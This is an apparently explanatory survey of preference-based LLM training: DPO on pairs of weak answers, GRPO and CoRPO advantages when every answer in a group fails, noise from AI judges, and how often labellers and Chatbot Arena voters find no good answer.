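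Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results. The preference data for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model contains answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. They replaced these answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the Olmo model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the versions using a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from single-pair data than from the original data.

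Curci and colleagues blame cues that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent. Someone who always picked the answer with bullet points, and guessed when both or neither had them, would identify the chosen answer 75 per cent of the time. In general, the figure is 50 per cent plus half the difference between the two rates. More data doesn't reduce it, because the same model writes every chosen answer. In one dataset, the chosen answer was longer in 82 per cent of pairs. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting perfectly distinguished the answers of one pair of models.

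DPO can learn such a cue instead of quality, then exaggerate it as it did with the headings. The trained models became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers in the single-pair data, but their benchmark results didn't improve to match. To test whether diversity weakens the cues, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and ranked those models by benchmark results, without using a judge to assess individual answers. They didn't remove the cues directly. For three of four trained models, the more diverse data gave better results than a single pair, though still much worse than the judge-ranked data.

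These results conflict with Geng's finding that 3B-over-1.5B pairs matched the original data for both Tülu 3 and a 7B Olmo 2 model. The experiments used different trained models, prompts and answer-writing models, and none of them isolates which difference matters. Poor chosen answers had little to do with the failure, though, because some of them came from models with 27 or 32 billion parameters. If labellers rank several answers from one model, the source of an answer can't reveal whether it won, but its style still can if the labellers consistently favour that style.

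### Does the level matter when the gap is the same?

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of absolute quality more directly in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. From UltraFeedback they selected 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score. They trained two models on each set with DPO. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, with and without a correction for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

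| | Before training | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, corrected | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
| Llama-3-8B, uncorrected | 10.19% | 6.34% | 7.58% |
| Mistral-7B, corrected | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |
| Mistral-7B, uncorrected | 1.24% | 2.42% | 1.93% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than that of the score difference. Their results don't clearly support even a slight effect, because the low-quality pairs worked slightly better for Llama. The differences are also about as large as the standard errors reported for the starting models, so chance could explain them.

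A more basic limitation is that both answers in a pair had the same score, so there was little reason to call one chosen and the other rejected. The test shows that the quality of the answers matters little when the ranking contains almost no information, but it doesn't show whether a clear gap between two poor answers is as useful as an equally clear gap between two good ones.

Pang and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger gaps gave better results. This agrees with Geng's finding, although neither test controlled for the overall quality of the two answers.

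In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue the opposite, that weak sets of answers are poor training material. They sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality, sampled several answers to each from Llama-3-8B and scored the answers with a reward model. Ambiguous or incomplete prompts lowered the scores of both the best and the worst answers.

They give two reasons why this should matter. First, if the chosen answer is poor, DPO pushes the model towards a poor example. Second, DPO gives each update a weight that shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. The weight is 0.5 when the model's implied reward gap is 0 but only 0.018 when the gap is 4. A very bad rejected answer is easy to separate from the chosen one, so the pair soon contributes almost nothing to training.

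To test the argument, they had GPT-4o rewrite prompts whenever either of two sampled answers scored below a threshold, and then generated new answers. After DPO training on 32,000 prompts, Llama-3-8B's corrected win rate on the same type of test was 11.90 per cent with the original prompts and 18.78 per cent with the rewritten ones. Mistral-7B's rose from 12.95 to 14.60 per cent, though its average scores on two other tests fell slightly. Llama's rate was only 9.00 per cent when the original data was filtered by reward instead of rewritten. The weaker sets may therefore have contained useful information, although filtering also left less data.

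The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Pang and colleagues removed the score gap and varied the score level, while Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and varied both. Rewriting a prompt changes the task, the level, the gap and probably how reliably a judge can order the answers. Even taken together, the three sets of results don't show how much of the improvement from rewriting came from the chosen answers being better.

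The disagreement is about whether the chosen answer has to be a good example. Geng's results are evidence against a strict version of that claim, because models improved when trained to prefer answers weaker than their own. The results also show that very weak chosen answers help less, as expected from the argument about the upward push. Measuring how much less would require an experiment that uses pairs of poor answers and pairs of good answers to the same prompts, with equal quality gaps within the pairs and equally reliable labels.

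### How DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO doesn't always raise the probability of the chosen answer. Of Geng's 21 datasets, only two made the model worse. In those two, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers came from the 32B or 14B model. During training on these datasets, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability.

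The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, even if both drop, for example by 0.5 for the chosen answer and 2.5 for the rejected one. The same network computes both probabilities, and the answers often share many words, so a training step that makes one answer less likely can also change the probability of the other.

A small calculation shows when the chosen answer falls. Let g₊ be the direction in which a change to the network's weights raises the chosen answer's log-probability fastest, with its length equal to the rate of increase, and let g₋ be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the weights along g₊ − g₋. To a close approximation, for a small step, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

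|g₊|² − g₊·g₋,

where the last term measures how far the two directions overlap. If |g₊|² is 1 and the overlap is 1.5, the change is −0.5. If |g₋|² is 4, the rejected answer changes by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, which gives the figures above. A large overlap is more likely when the answers are similar, and Pang and colleagues cite several studies that link the problem to pairs that are hard to tell apart.

Whether the fall is harmful depends on how good the two answers are compared with what the model usually writes. Geng and colleagues suspect that it is worst when both are much better, because training then suppresses good behaviour. When both are poor, making them rarer could be an improvement. Suppose a model gives tax answers A and D 10 per cent of the time each and a good answer 5 per cent of the time. After training, it gives A 6 per cent of the time and D 1 per cent, so A is now more likely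 than D, and 13 percentage points have gone to other answers. The model is much better if they went to the good answer, and worse if they went to answers worse than D or to the repeated meaningless token seen in the driving experiment, but the training loss is the same either way.

Developers can add a term to the loss that stops the chosen answer's probability from falling, or combine DPO with SFT on the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues tested three losses designed to prevent this fall. Llama-3-8B models trained with them had corrected win rates of 4.3 to 4.6 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for ordinary DPO. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result suggests that preventing the fall doesn't guarantee a better model.

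Their own method uses DPO on pairs with a clear score gap, then SFT on the chosen answers from the closest pairs, which make up about an eighth of the data. It reached 14.4 per cent on the same test but did worse than DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. When they moved more pairs from DPO to SFT, the corrected win rate fell to 6.5 and then 3.8 per cent. The method selects pairs by their score gap, so it treats two equally good answers the same as two equally bad ones. When both are bad, SFT trains the model on a bad answer and does the harm that DPO avoided in Geng's experiments.

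Answers that are poor guides to the solution can still teach a model the required format. On the search task in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, DPO reduced the share of the model's outputs in that format from 97 to 83 per cent. The researchers then removed badly formatted answers from the chosen set, which weaker models had written. With this filtered set, a method that combines preference training with imitation of the chosen answers restored the share to 97 per cent.

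## Reinforcement learning that rewards the best answer in a failed group

Reinforcement learning scores the model's new answers throughout training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each new answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Training can therefore make the best answer more likely even when all of them fail.

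### How GRPO compares answers

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. This network is often about as large as the language model. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of a group of answers. The model writes the group, typically 4 to 16 answers, in response to one prompt, and a program, a reward model or an AI judge gives each answer a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

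*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a maths question four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5, so the two correct answers have positive advantages and the two wrong ones have negative ones.

Adding the same amount to every reward in a group raises the mean by that amount, so the advantages don't change. GRPO therefore discards the overall level of the rewards, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, even when the rewards measure absolute quality. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO uses only which answer scored higher when a group has two answers. This is because dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into advantages of +1 and −1.

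### The best of four failures

Suppose that a negative reward means failure and that four answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean is −1.75, so the first three each have an advantage of −0.25 and the last has an advantage of +0.75. Training reinforces the last answer although it failed. The table compares this group with four others.

| Rewards | Mean | Advantage of the last answer | Divided by the standard deviation |
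|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −1 (all fail) | −1.75 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 (all pass) | 1.25 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| −2, −2, −2, 1 (only the last passes) | −1.25 | +2.25 | +1.73 |
| −2, −2, −2, −1.9 (all fail) | −1.975 | +0.075 | +1.73 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 (all fail) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When three of four answers have the same reward and the fourth has a higher one, the fourth answer's normalised advantage is always 1.73. A failed answer that is barely better than the rest is therefore reinforced as strongly as the only correct answer in a group.

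*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failed answer should never have a positive advantage. GRPO gives a failed answer one whenever its reward is above the group mean, which happens most often early in training and on hard tasks. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18 per cent of the answers had failed but still had a positive advantage.

### When every answer gets the same reward

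In the last row of the table, all four answers are equally bad and GRPO corrects none of them. The formula for the normalised advantage gives 0/0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that software either adds a small constant to the standard deviation or skips the group, and the rewards have no effect either way. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that the same happens if every answer in the group is unsafe. Only the KL penalty still acts on such a group.

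Latif and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompts during training to avoid groups of uniformly unsafe answers. They suspect that this often produced groups of eight equally good answers, which also gave the model nothing to learn from. GRPO showed no learning on their original 30 prompts, and they had to expand the set to 1,000. They didn't report how many groups had identical rewards, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

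Groups in which every answer is wrong can be very common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 maths problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Simple programs marked each answer right or wrong, and in 65 to 67 per cent of the groups all eight got the same mark. The programs marked only about a quarter of all the answers right, so at most about a quarter of the groups can have been entirely right, and at least 38 per cent must have been entirely wrong.

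When every answer in a group fails, right-or-wrong marks give them all the same reward, so GRPO reinforces none of them. Developers use graded rewards because they carry more information than a pass or fail, including which failures came closest. Those differences in reward let a model learn from a failed group, but they also allow GRPO to reinforce a failed answer.

### CoRPO's correctness threshold

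Garg and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company Cerebras, proposed correctness-relative policy optimisation (CoRPO) in November 2025 and revised their paper in 2026. It changes only the baseline, the number that the method subtracts from each reward:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean).

With a threshold of 0, the group with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1 has a baseline of 0 instead of −1.75, so the advantages are −2, −2, −2 and −1. Once the group mean is above the threshold, CoRPO works like GRPO and scores correct answers against one another. CoRPO could also discourage every answer in a group where all the rewards are −2, since each would have an advantage of −2. Garg and colleagues didn't test this, because they removed groups with identical rewards from training.

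They trained Qwen3-8B as a verifier, a model that judges other models' work. It saw a question with one correct and one incorrect solution and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, from "very confident it is wrong" to "very confident it is right". The reward depended on the difference between the two ratings:

| Rating of the correct solution minus rating of the incorrect one | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
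| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

Here, an answer is a verifier's verdict on two solutions, and it fails if it doesn't rate the correct one higher. In one example, the verifier gave −1 to the correct program and 1 to the incorrect one, and this verdict earned a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave the wrong verdict an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO gave it an advantage of −1.

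Garg and colleagues trained one pair of verifiers on code and another on mathematics, then tested both pairs on both subjects. "Average accuracy" in the next table is the mean over 16 attempts at each task. "Any of 16" is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt was right.

| Training and test | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Any of 16, GRPO | Any of 16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
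| Code, tested on code | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Code, tested on maths | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Maths, tested on maths | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Maths, tested on code | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

GRPO scored higher in the field used for training, and CoRPO in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO produces more general patterns of reasoning, but the differences are too small to establish this. The tests contained 196 coding tasks and 157 maths tasks, so CoRPO's lead on "any of 16" outside the training field comes to about two maths tasks and one coding task. Garg and colleagues give no margins of error. "Any of 16" is also a weak measure for a choice between two solutions, since a verifier that rated at random would score more than 99 per cent.

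CoRPO's largest gains over GRPO outside the training field were on problems of medium difficulty. After training on maths, average accuracy on medium coding problems was 67.2 per cent with CoRPO and 62.5 per cent with GRPO. After training on code, accuracy on medium maths problems was 82.3 per cent with CoRPO and 78.2 per cent with GRPO, but CoRPO was less accurate on medium coding problems, at 88.8 per cent against 93.1 per cent.

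Even if CoRPO does generalise better, its treatment of failed answers may not be the reason. Its higher baseline also shrinks the advantages of correct answers. In the group with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and 1, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.25, while CoRPO gives it only +1. At the start of CoRPO training, positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, while in GRPO the two contributed equally. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, under GRPO, positive updates moved a model towards the answers it gave at the end of training, and negative updates worked against the positive ones. This fits the idea that negative updates keep a model trying alternatives. Any improvement from CoRPO may therefore come from slowing the model's convergence on the answers it already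 tends to give. Cancelling only the positive advantages of failed answers would separate the two explanations.

### Why the baseline doesn't change the average update

A standard result in reinforcement learning weakens the objection to GRPO. Each sampled answer y moves the model by its advantage times ∇log π(y | x), the change in the weights that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. If the baseline b doesn't depend on y, its average contribution is

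−b · Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = −b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = −b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Any such baseline gives the same update on average.

GRPO's group mean includes answer y's own reward, so it depends partly on y. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that this shortens the average update without changing its direction. With groups of four, the average update is three quarters as long as it would be if the mean were independent of y. This holds when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and each reward depends only on its own answer.

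The same reasoning applies to CoRPO on very hard prompts. If the group mean never reaches the threshold, the baseline is always the threshold, which is constant. CoRPO's average update then points in the same direction as GRPO's, and both make the less bad failures more likely relative to the worse ones. The baseline depends on the sampled answers in a way that changes the direction only when the mean reaches the threshold in some groups but not in others.

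A failed answer can gain probability even when its advantage is negative. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, with rewards of −2, −1 and 1. It samples the −2 answer three times and the −1 answer once. The table shows the probabilities after one training step of size 0.1.

| Answer | Before | After GRPO | After CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (−2), sampled three times | 70% | 67.0% | 66.1% |
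| Less bad (−1), sampled once | 25% | 27.8% | 28.4% |
| Correct (1), not sampled | 5% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

CoRPO pushes the less bad answer down once, with a strength of 1, but it pushes the worst answer down three times with a strength of 2. The probability taken from the worst answer goes to the other two, so the correct answer and the less bad answer both gain more than under GRPO. The calculation assumes that training can adjust the three answers separately, which isn't possible in a real network.

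### Small groups and skipped groups

If the average update doesn't cause harm, any harm must come from variation between groups, the rewards themselves, or details of the update such as dividing by the standard deviation.

Variation matters most in small groups. Garg and colleagues estimated the true mean reward on 80 tasks from 128 attempts each, then repeatedly drew groups of eight. GRPO's baseline was too low in nearly half of the groups, which inflated every advantage in them. This is expected, because an average that is right overall will be too low in some groups and too high in others. Garg and colleagues argue that a low baseline does more harm than a high one, because inflated advantages make a model converge too early on answers it already tends to give. In one result consistent with this, GRPO's "any of 16" score on hard coding problems fell from 87.0 per cent midway through training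 to 81.7 at the end, while CoRPO's rose from 75.6 to 80.9.

Skipping groups with identical rewards introduces an error in the other direction, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and answers it in groups of four. About two thirds of the groups are entirely wrong and are skipped. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the baseline is the share of right answers, which averages 0.29 when it should be 0.10. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and raising the baseline further makes this worse. The analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't establish what happens with graded ones.

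*MC-GRPO* (2026) shows how a small group can reverse the direction of an update. An answer with a reward of 0.5 moved from one side of the mean to the other when the group shrank from eight answers to four. The more advantages had their signs deliberately reversed during training, the lower the final score on school maths problems. The paper proposes subtracting the group's median instead, because a single extreme reward affects it less than the mean. But the median in the failed group is −2, so the best failure would still have an advantage of +1.

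### Whether the less bad answer is progress

Reinforcing the best of several failed answers is useful if that answer is closer to a good one. The delta-learning experiments gave some evidence for this, since models improved by learning to prefer weak answers to weaker ones. In Garg's verifier task, a reward of −1 instead of −2 means the verifier was less confident in a wrong verdict, which is a modest improvement.

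Garg and colleagues restrict their argument to tasks where an answer is objectively right or wrong but the rewards are uncalibrated, so they don't reliably reflect how good an answer is. This might happen when an AI judge gives partial credit for a confident tone. If two answers to the tax question both invent a source, and the judge scores the more polished one higher, GRPO trains the model to make its inventions more polished. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, notes more generally that GRPO reinforces an answer just because it scores above the group average, so a reward model that ranks answers in the wrong order can cause GRPO to reinforce the worse ones.

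A threshold doesn't help when the wrong answers have high rewards. Some developers have no answer key and reward whichever answer most of the group gave. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), 18 of 32 answers share the same error, 10 are correct and 4 contain other errors. The 18 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is about 0.56, so the shared error has an advantage of +0.44 and the correct answer has −0.56. CoRPO would change nothing here unless its threshold were above 0.56, and even then the shared error would have the highest advantage.

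The same limit applies when the reward is itself a ranking, such as the share of the group that an answer beats. The best failed answer then always gets a high reward, so no threshold on that reward can identify it as a failure. Gao and colleagues add that the result about average updates doesn't cover such rewards, because each answer's reward depends on the others. The average share of wins in a group is always the same, so training can't raise it, but GRPO still trains the model to produce answers that beat the others in their group. In groups of four, GRPO gives this competition a third more weight than a fixed baseline would.

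Relying on order alone can still work well. *GOPO* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the ranks of the rewards within each group, on the grounds that reward models trained on comparisons are most reliable about order. The method gives the best answer in every group a positive advantage, however bad the group is, and reportedly trained better models than GRPO across several tasks and model sizes. Ranks also tend to produce larger updates, especially in small groups, which may explain part of the gain. The comparison doesn't isolate failed groups, but it suggests that reinforcing a relative winner isn't usually harmful.

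### How noisy judges reverse an advantage

Subtracting the group's mean score removes a judge's harshness if it is equal for every answer, but it doesn't remove errors that differ between answers. The lenient labeller scored the four tax answers 4, 3, 3 and 2, which gives answer A an advantage of +1. When the harsh labeller scored A and the lenient one scored the rest, the scores were 2, 3, 3 and 2. The mean is then 2.5, so A's advantage is −0.5, and training would make A less likely even though both labellers ranked it first.

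An AI judge can make errors of this kind even when it scores the same content. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had three AI judges score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They also made 55 versions of each plan with different wording or order but the same content. In one case, changing the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

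Zheng and colleagues derive the chance that an advantage has the correct sign. For an answer one standard deviation from the group's true mean, it is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where G is the group size, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the variance of the true rewards in the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. With groups of eight, the sign is right 86 per cent of the time if the errors are as large as the true differences, 70 per cent if they are twice as large and 58 per cent if they are five times as large. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

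The reliability of the signs therefore depends on how large the errors are relative to the true differences between the answers. On plans for eight people, the variance in scores between versions of a poor plan was 0.25, against 1.10 for medium and good ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, which also reduces the real differences between poor answers, so steadier scores don't make the signs more reliable. On plans for two people, the scores of poor plans varied more than those of better ones (0.86 against 0.59).

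They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a reward that judged each traveller's satisfaction separately and fixed the travellers' weights in advance. On new trips, the model's plans scored 7.07 for the group's overall satisfaction, compared with 6.50 after training with a judge's single overall score for each plan and 6.17 before training. The two rewards also measured different things, so steadier scores may explain only part of the improvement.

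Programs that check answers by fixed rules reverse the signs of advantages far less often. Xin compared four such checkers and found that any two disagreed about the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83 per cent of groups. Their mistakes tend to affect whole groups. The correlation between errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53, although some of this may reflect how hard each problem was. If a checker can't read a particular way of writing fractions and rejects all eight correct answers in a group, the rewards are identical and the group gives GRPO no training signal.

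## How often labelling projects meet sets with no good answer

Only a few projects have published how often their labellers had no good answer to choose from. Their figures range from 10 to 35 per cent, but the projects chose prompts and defined bad answers differently.

### Unsafe pairs in the Llama 2 data

The highest share of sets with no good answer comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat models it released that year. Labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and had to pick one. They then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". They couldn't reject both answers, but in the safety part of the project, Meta also collected a label for whether the answers were safe.

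In Meta's safety data, both answers were safe in 47 per cent of pairs, only the preferred answer was safe in 18 per cent, and both were unsafe in 35 per cent. Meta left out pairs in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that safer answers would also be better.

Meta told its safety labellers to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which try to provoke an unsafe answer, so the 35 per cent doesn't describe ordinary use. An unsafe answer may also be good in other respects. Meta gives the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb, which could count as helpful. Meta describes no similar label for its helpfulness data, so the share of pairs with two unhelpful answers is unknown.

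The figures suggest that failures cluster on certain prompts. Across the safety pairs, 44 per cent of answers were unsafe. If the two answers in each pair had failed independently, both would have been unsafe in about 19 per cent of pairs, but the actual figure was 35 per cent. Including the pairs that Meta left out would narrow this gap, but closing it would require about 63 omitted pairs for every 100 kept. A developer who responds to a poor pair by sampling more answers to the same prompt may therefore just get more failures.

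Meta trained its safety reward model on all the safety pairs, including those with no safe answer. Nvidia discarded the HelpSteer2 pairs that labellers had marked as having no valid answer.

### The InstructGPT and Llama 3 forms

Labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT first rated each answer separately from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, and OpenAI encouraged them to tie answers of similar quality. A labeller could therefore rank tax answer A first and still rate it 2. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings but don't report how often the top-ranked answer had a low rating.

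A count of sets with no good answer would be hard to interpret because OpenAI changed its instructions to labellers during the project. It told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A useful answer with an invented source could therefore do well under the first instruction but badly under the second. Labellers also skipped prompts when the task was very unclear, which probably removed some of the sets most likely to contain no good answer.

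Under the instructions for the final evaluations, if two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. A rule like this gives the order a definite meaning even when no answer in the set is good.

For Llama 3, Meta again used four grades of preference (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It also encouraged labellers to improve their chosen answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some sets therefore contained three answers, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. In the tax example, a labeller could pick answer A and delete the invented source from it, and the reward model would learn that A was better than D but worse than the version without the invented source. An edit still doesn't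 show whether the chosen answer was bad, because labellers could improve good answers too. Meta doesn't say how many answers labellers edited.

Meta then filtered the pairs by how much better one answer was than the other, regardless of how good either was. It trained on pairs in the top two grades, "significantly better" and "better", and discarded the rest as too similar. Its earlier results give a reason to discard similar pairs. On new safety pairs, the Llama 2 safety reward model's ranking matched the labeller's 94 per cent of the time in the strongest grade of preference, but only 55 per cent in the weakest.

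In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that Meta wasted labels by merging the top two grades and dropping the others. In their experiments, finer grades made reward models more accurate, and so did including a certain proportion of tied pairs. But neither finer grades nor ties distinguish pairs of good answers from pairs of poor ones.

Under the labelling guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the same grade can apply to a pair of poor answers or a pair of correct ones. Labellers were to mark an answer "better" if it was misleading or broke some of the instructions while the other was completely wrong. They were to use the same grade if both answers were correct but one was significantly clearer.

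Outsiders can rarely count the sets with no good answer, because most companies publish neither their labels nor a total for such sets. For example, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about 8 million dollars on preference data for Llama 2, and notes that the data were not available.

### How the choice of prompts changes the share

Even a complete record wouldn't give a fixed rate of sets with no good answer, because developers change the prompts as their models improve. Meta made the Llama 3 prompts more complex after each round of training to target areas where the model was weak. Labellers on such a project can keep seeing sets of poor answers even as the model improves.

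Meta filtered some of Llama 3's coding data by having earlier versions of the model give each answer one point for correctness and one for style, then keeping only the answers with both points. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. A developer who discards every set with no good answer also risks losing difficult prompts, and anyone who later examined the finished dataset would underestimate how often labellers had met such sets.

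### "Both are bad" votes in Chatbot Arena

The largest public record comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0 per cent of the time and a tie 18.7 per cent. The monthly share of "both are bad" votes ranged from 13.8 to 20.6 per cent.

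The next table covers the votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout.

| Models in the pair | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Two dated versions from OpenAI or Anthropic | 13.0% |
| Two models with publicly released weights | 23.2% |
| Weakest third of pairs | 20.4% |
| Middle third | 16.3% |
| Strongest third | 14.5% |

Voters rejected both answers less often when the models were stronger, but they still rejected both about one time in seven in the strongest third.

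These figures only approximate the share of pairs with no good answer, because a voter who finds answer A poor but better than B can honestly choose either "A is better" or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues assume in their voting model that such a voter always chooses "both are bad". Some probably vote for A, in which case poor pairs are more common than "both are bad" votes. Another comparison site, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, replaces the tie option with "both good" and "both bad". Users who see no winner then have to say whether the answers are good or bad, but those who prefer one of two bad answers can still honestly choose either that answer or "both bad".

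The pairs aren't a random sample either. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength because their order was the least certain. This changes how often two weak models are compared.

The task matters too. On WebDev Arena, where models build websites, LMArena counted 26 per cent of votes as ties, compared with 35 per cent on Chatbot Arena. Both figures include votes that both answers were bad, and these were a much larger share of the ties on WebDev Arena. A website that doesn't work may be easier to reject than a mediocre piece of text.

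Newer data are harder to compare. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a set of 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, as the latest public release. LMArena's announcement of these data (2025) lists "both bad" as a separate outcome but doesn't give its share of the votes. Anyone counting the "both bad" votes would also have to allow for the fact that about 30 per cent of all votes follow an earlier one in the same conversation. After a "both bad" vote, the next two models each receive one of the rejected answers as context, so one pair of poor answers may lead to several rejections.

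*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a more recent but much smaller count, from four days of voting online and at a 2026 research conference on language models. Voters chose "both are bad" in 129 of 1,291 valid votes, or 10.0 per cent. The voters, the models and the rules for valid votes all differed from Chatbot Arena's, so the lower share doesn't show that poor pairs have become rarer.

Researchers who reuse these votes often lose the information that both answers were bad. Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as half a win for each side, the same as a tie, when they calculated how strong each model was. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a copy of the 2025 release, codes "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a set of 6,858 website comparisons whose creators removed all ties, probably including the pairs in which both sites were bad.

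### A standard that rises with the models

"Both are bad" votes didn't become rarer on Chatbot Arena as models got much better. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4 per cent of the time at the start of the period and 20.6 per cent at the end.

One explanation is that voters became harder to please. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 1.26 million votes on models whose versions never changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

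Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed about the same. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the remaining votes for a winner showed no trend. People can therefore change their minds about whether answers are acceptable while still agreeing on which is better. The monthly rise was similar for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points) and the strongest third (1.75 points), so it isn't peculiar to poor answers.

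New voters with higher standards don't account for all of the change. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, although they could identify voters only by network address. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote.

Harder prompts could explain some of the rise, but after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, difficulty, length and other features, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. The public log contains no prompt text, so they couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. They also couldn't tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at spotting faults.

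This matters for any project in which labellers judge whether an answer is acceptable. If they became harsher at the same rate as these voters, the same set of answers could pass in 2023 and fail in 2024, and a developer who pooled the two years' labels would mix two standards. But the drift was similar for most models, so Chen and colleagues could remove most of it from one model's results by measuring it on pairs of other unchanged models.

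### Why machine translation moved from rankings to scores

Machine translation researchers had to choose between rankings and scores long before chatbot developers did. In the annual WMT campaign, people judge translations from competing systems. In 2006, they scored each translation on a five-point scale for fluency (how well it read) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept). From 2007, they instead ranked up to five translations of the same text. Song and colleagues explain that evaluators agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier judgements, when they ranked.

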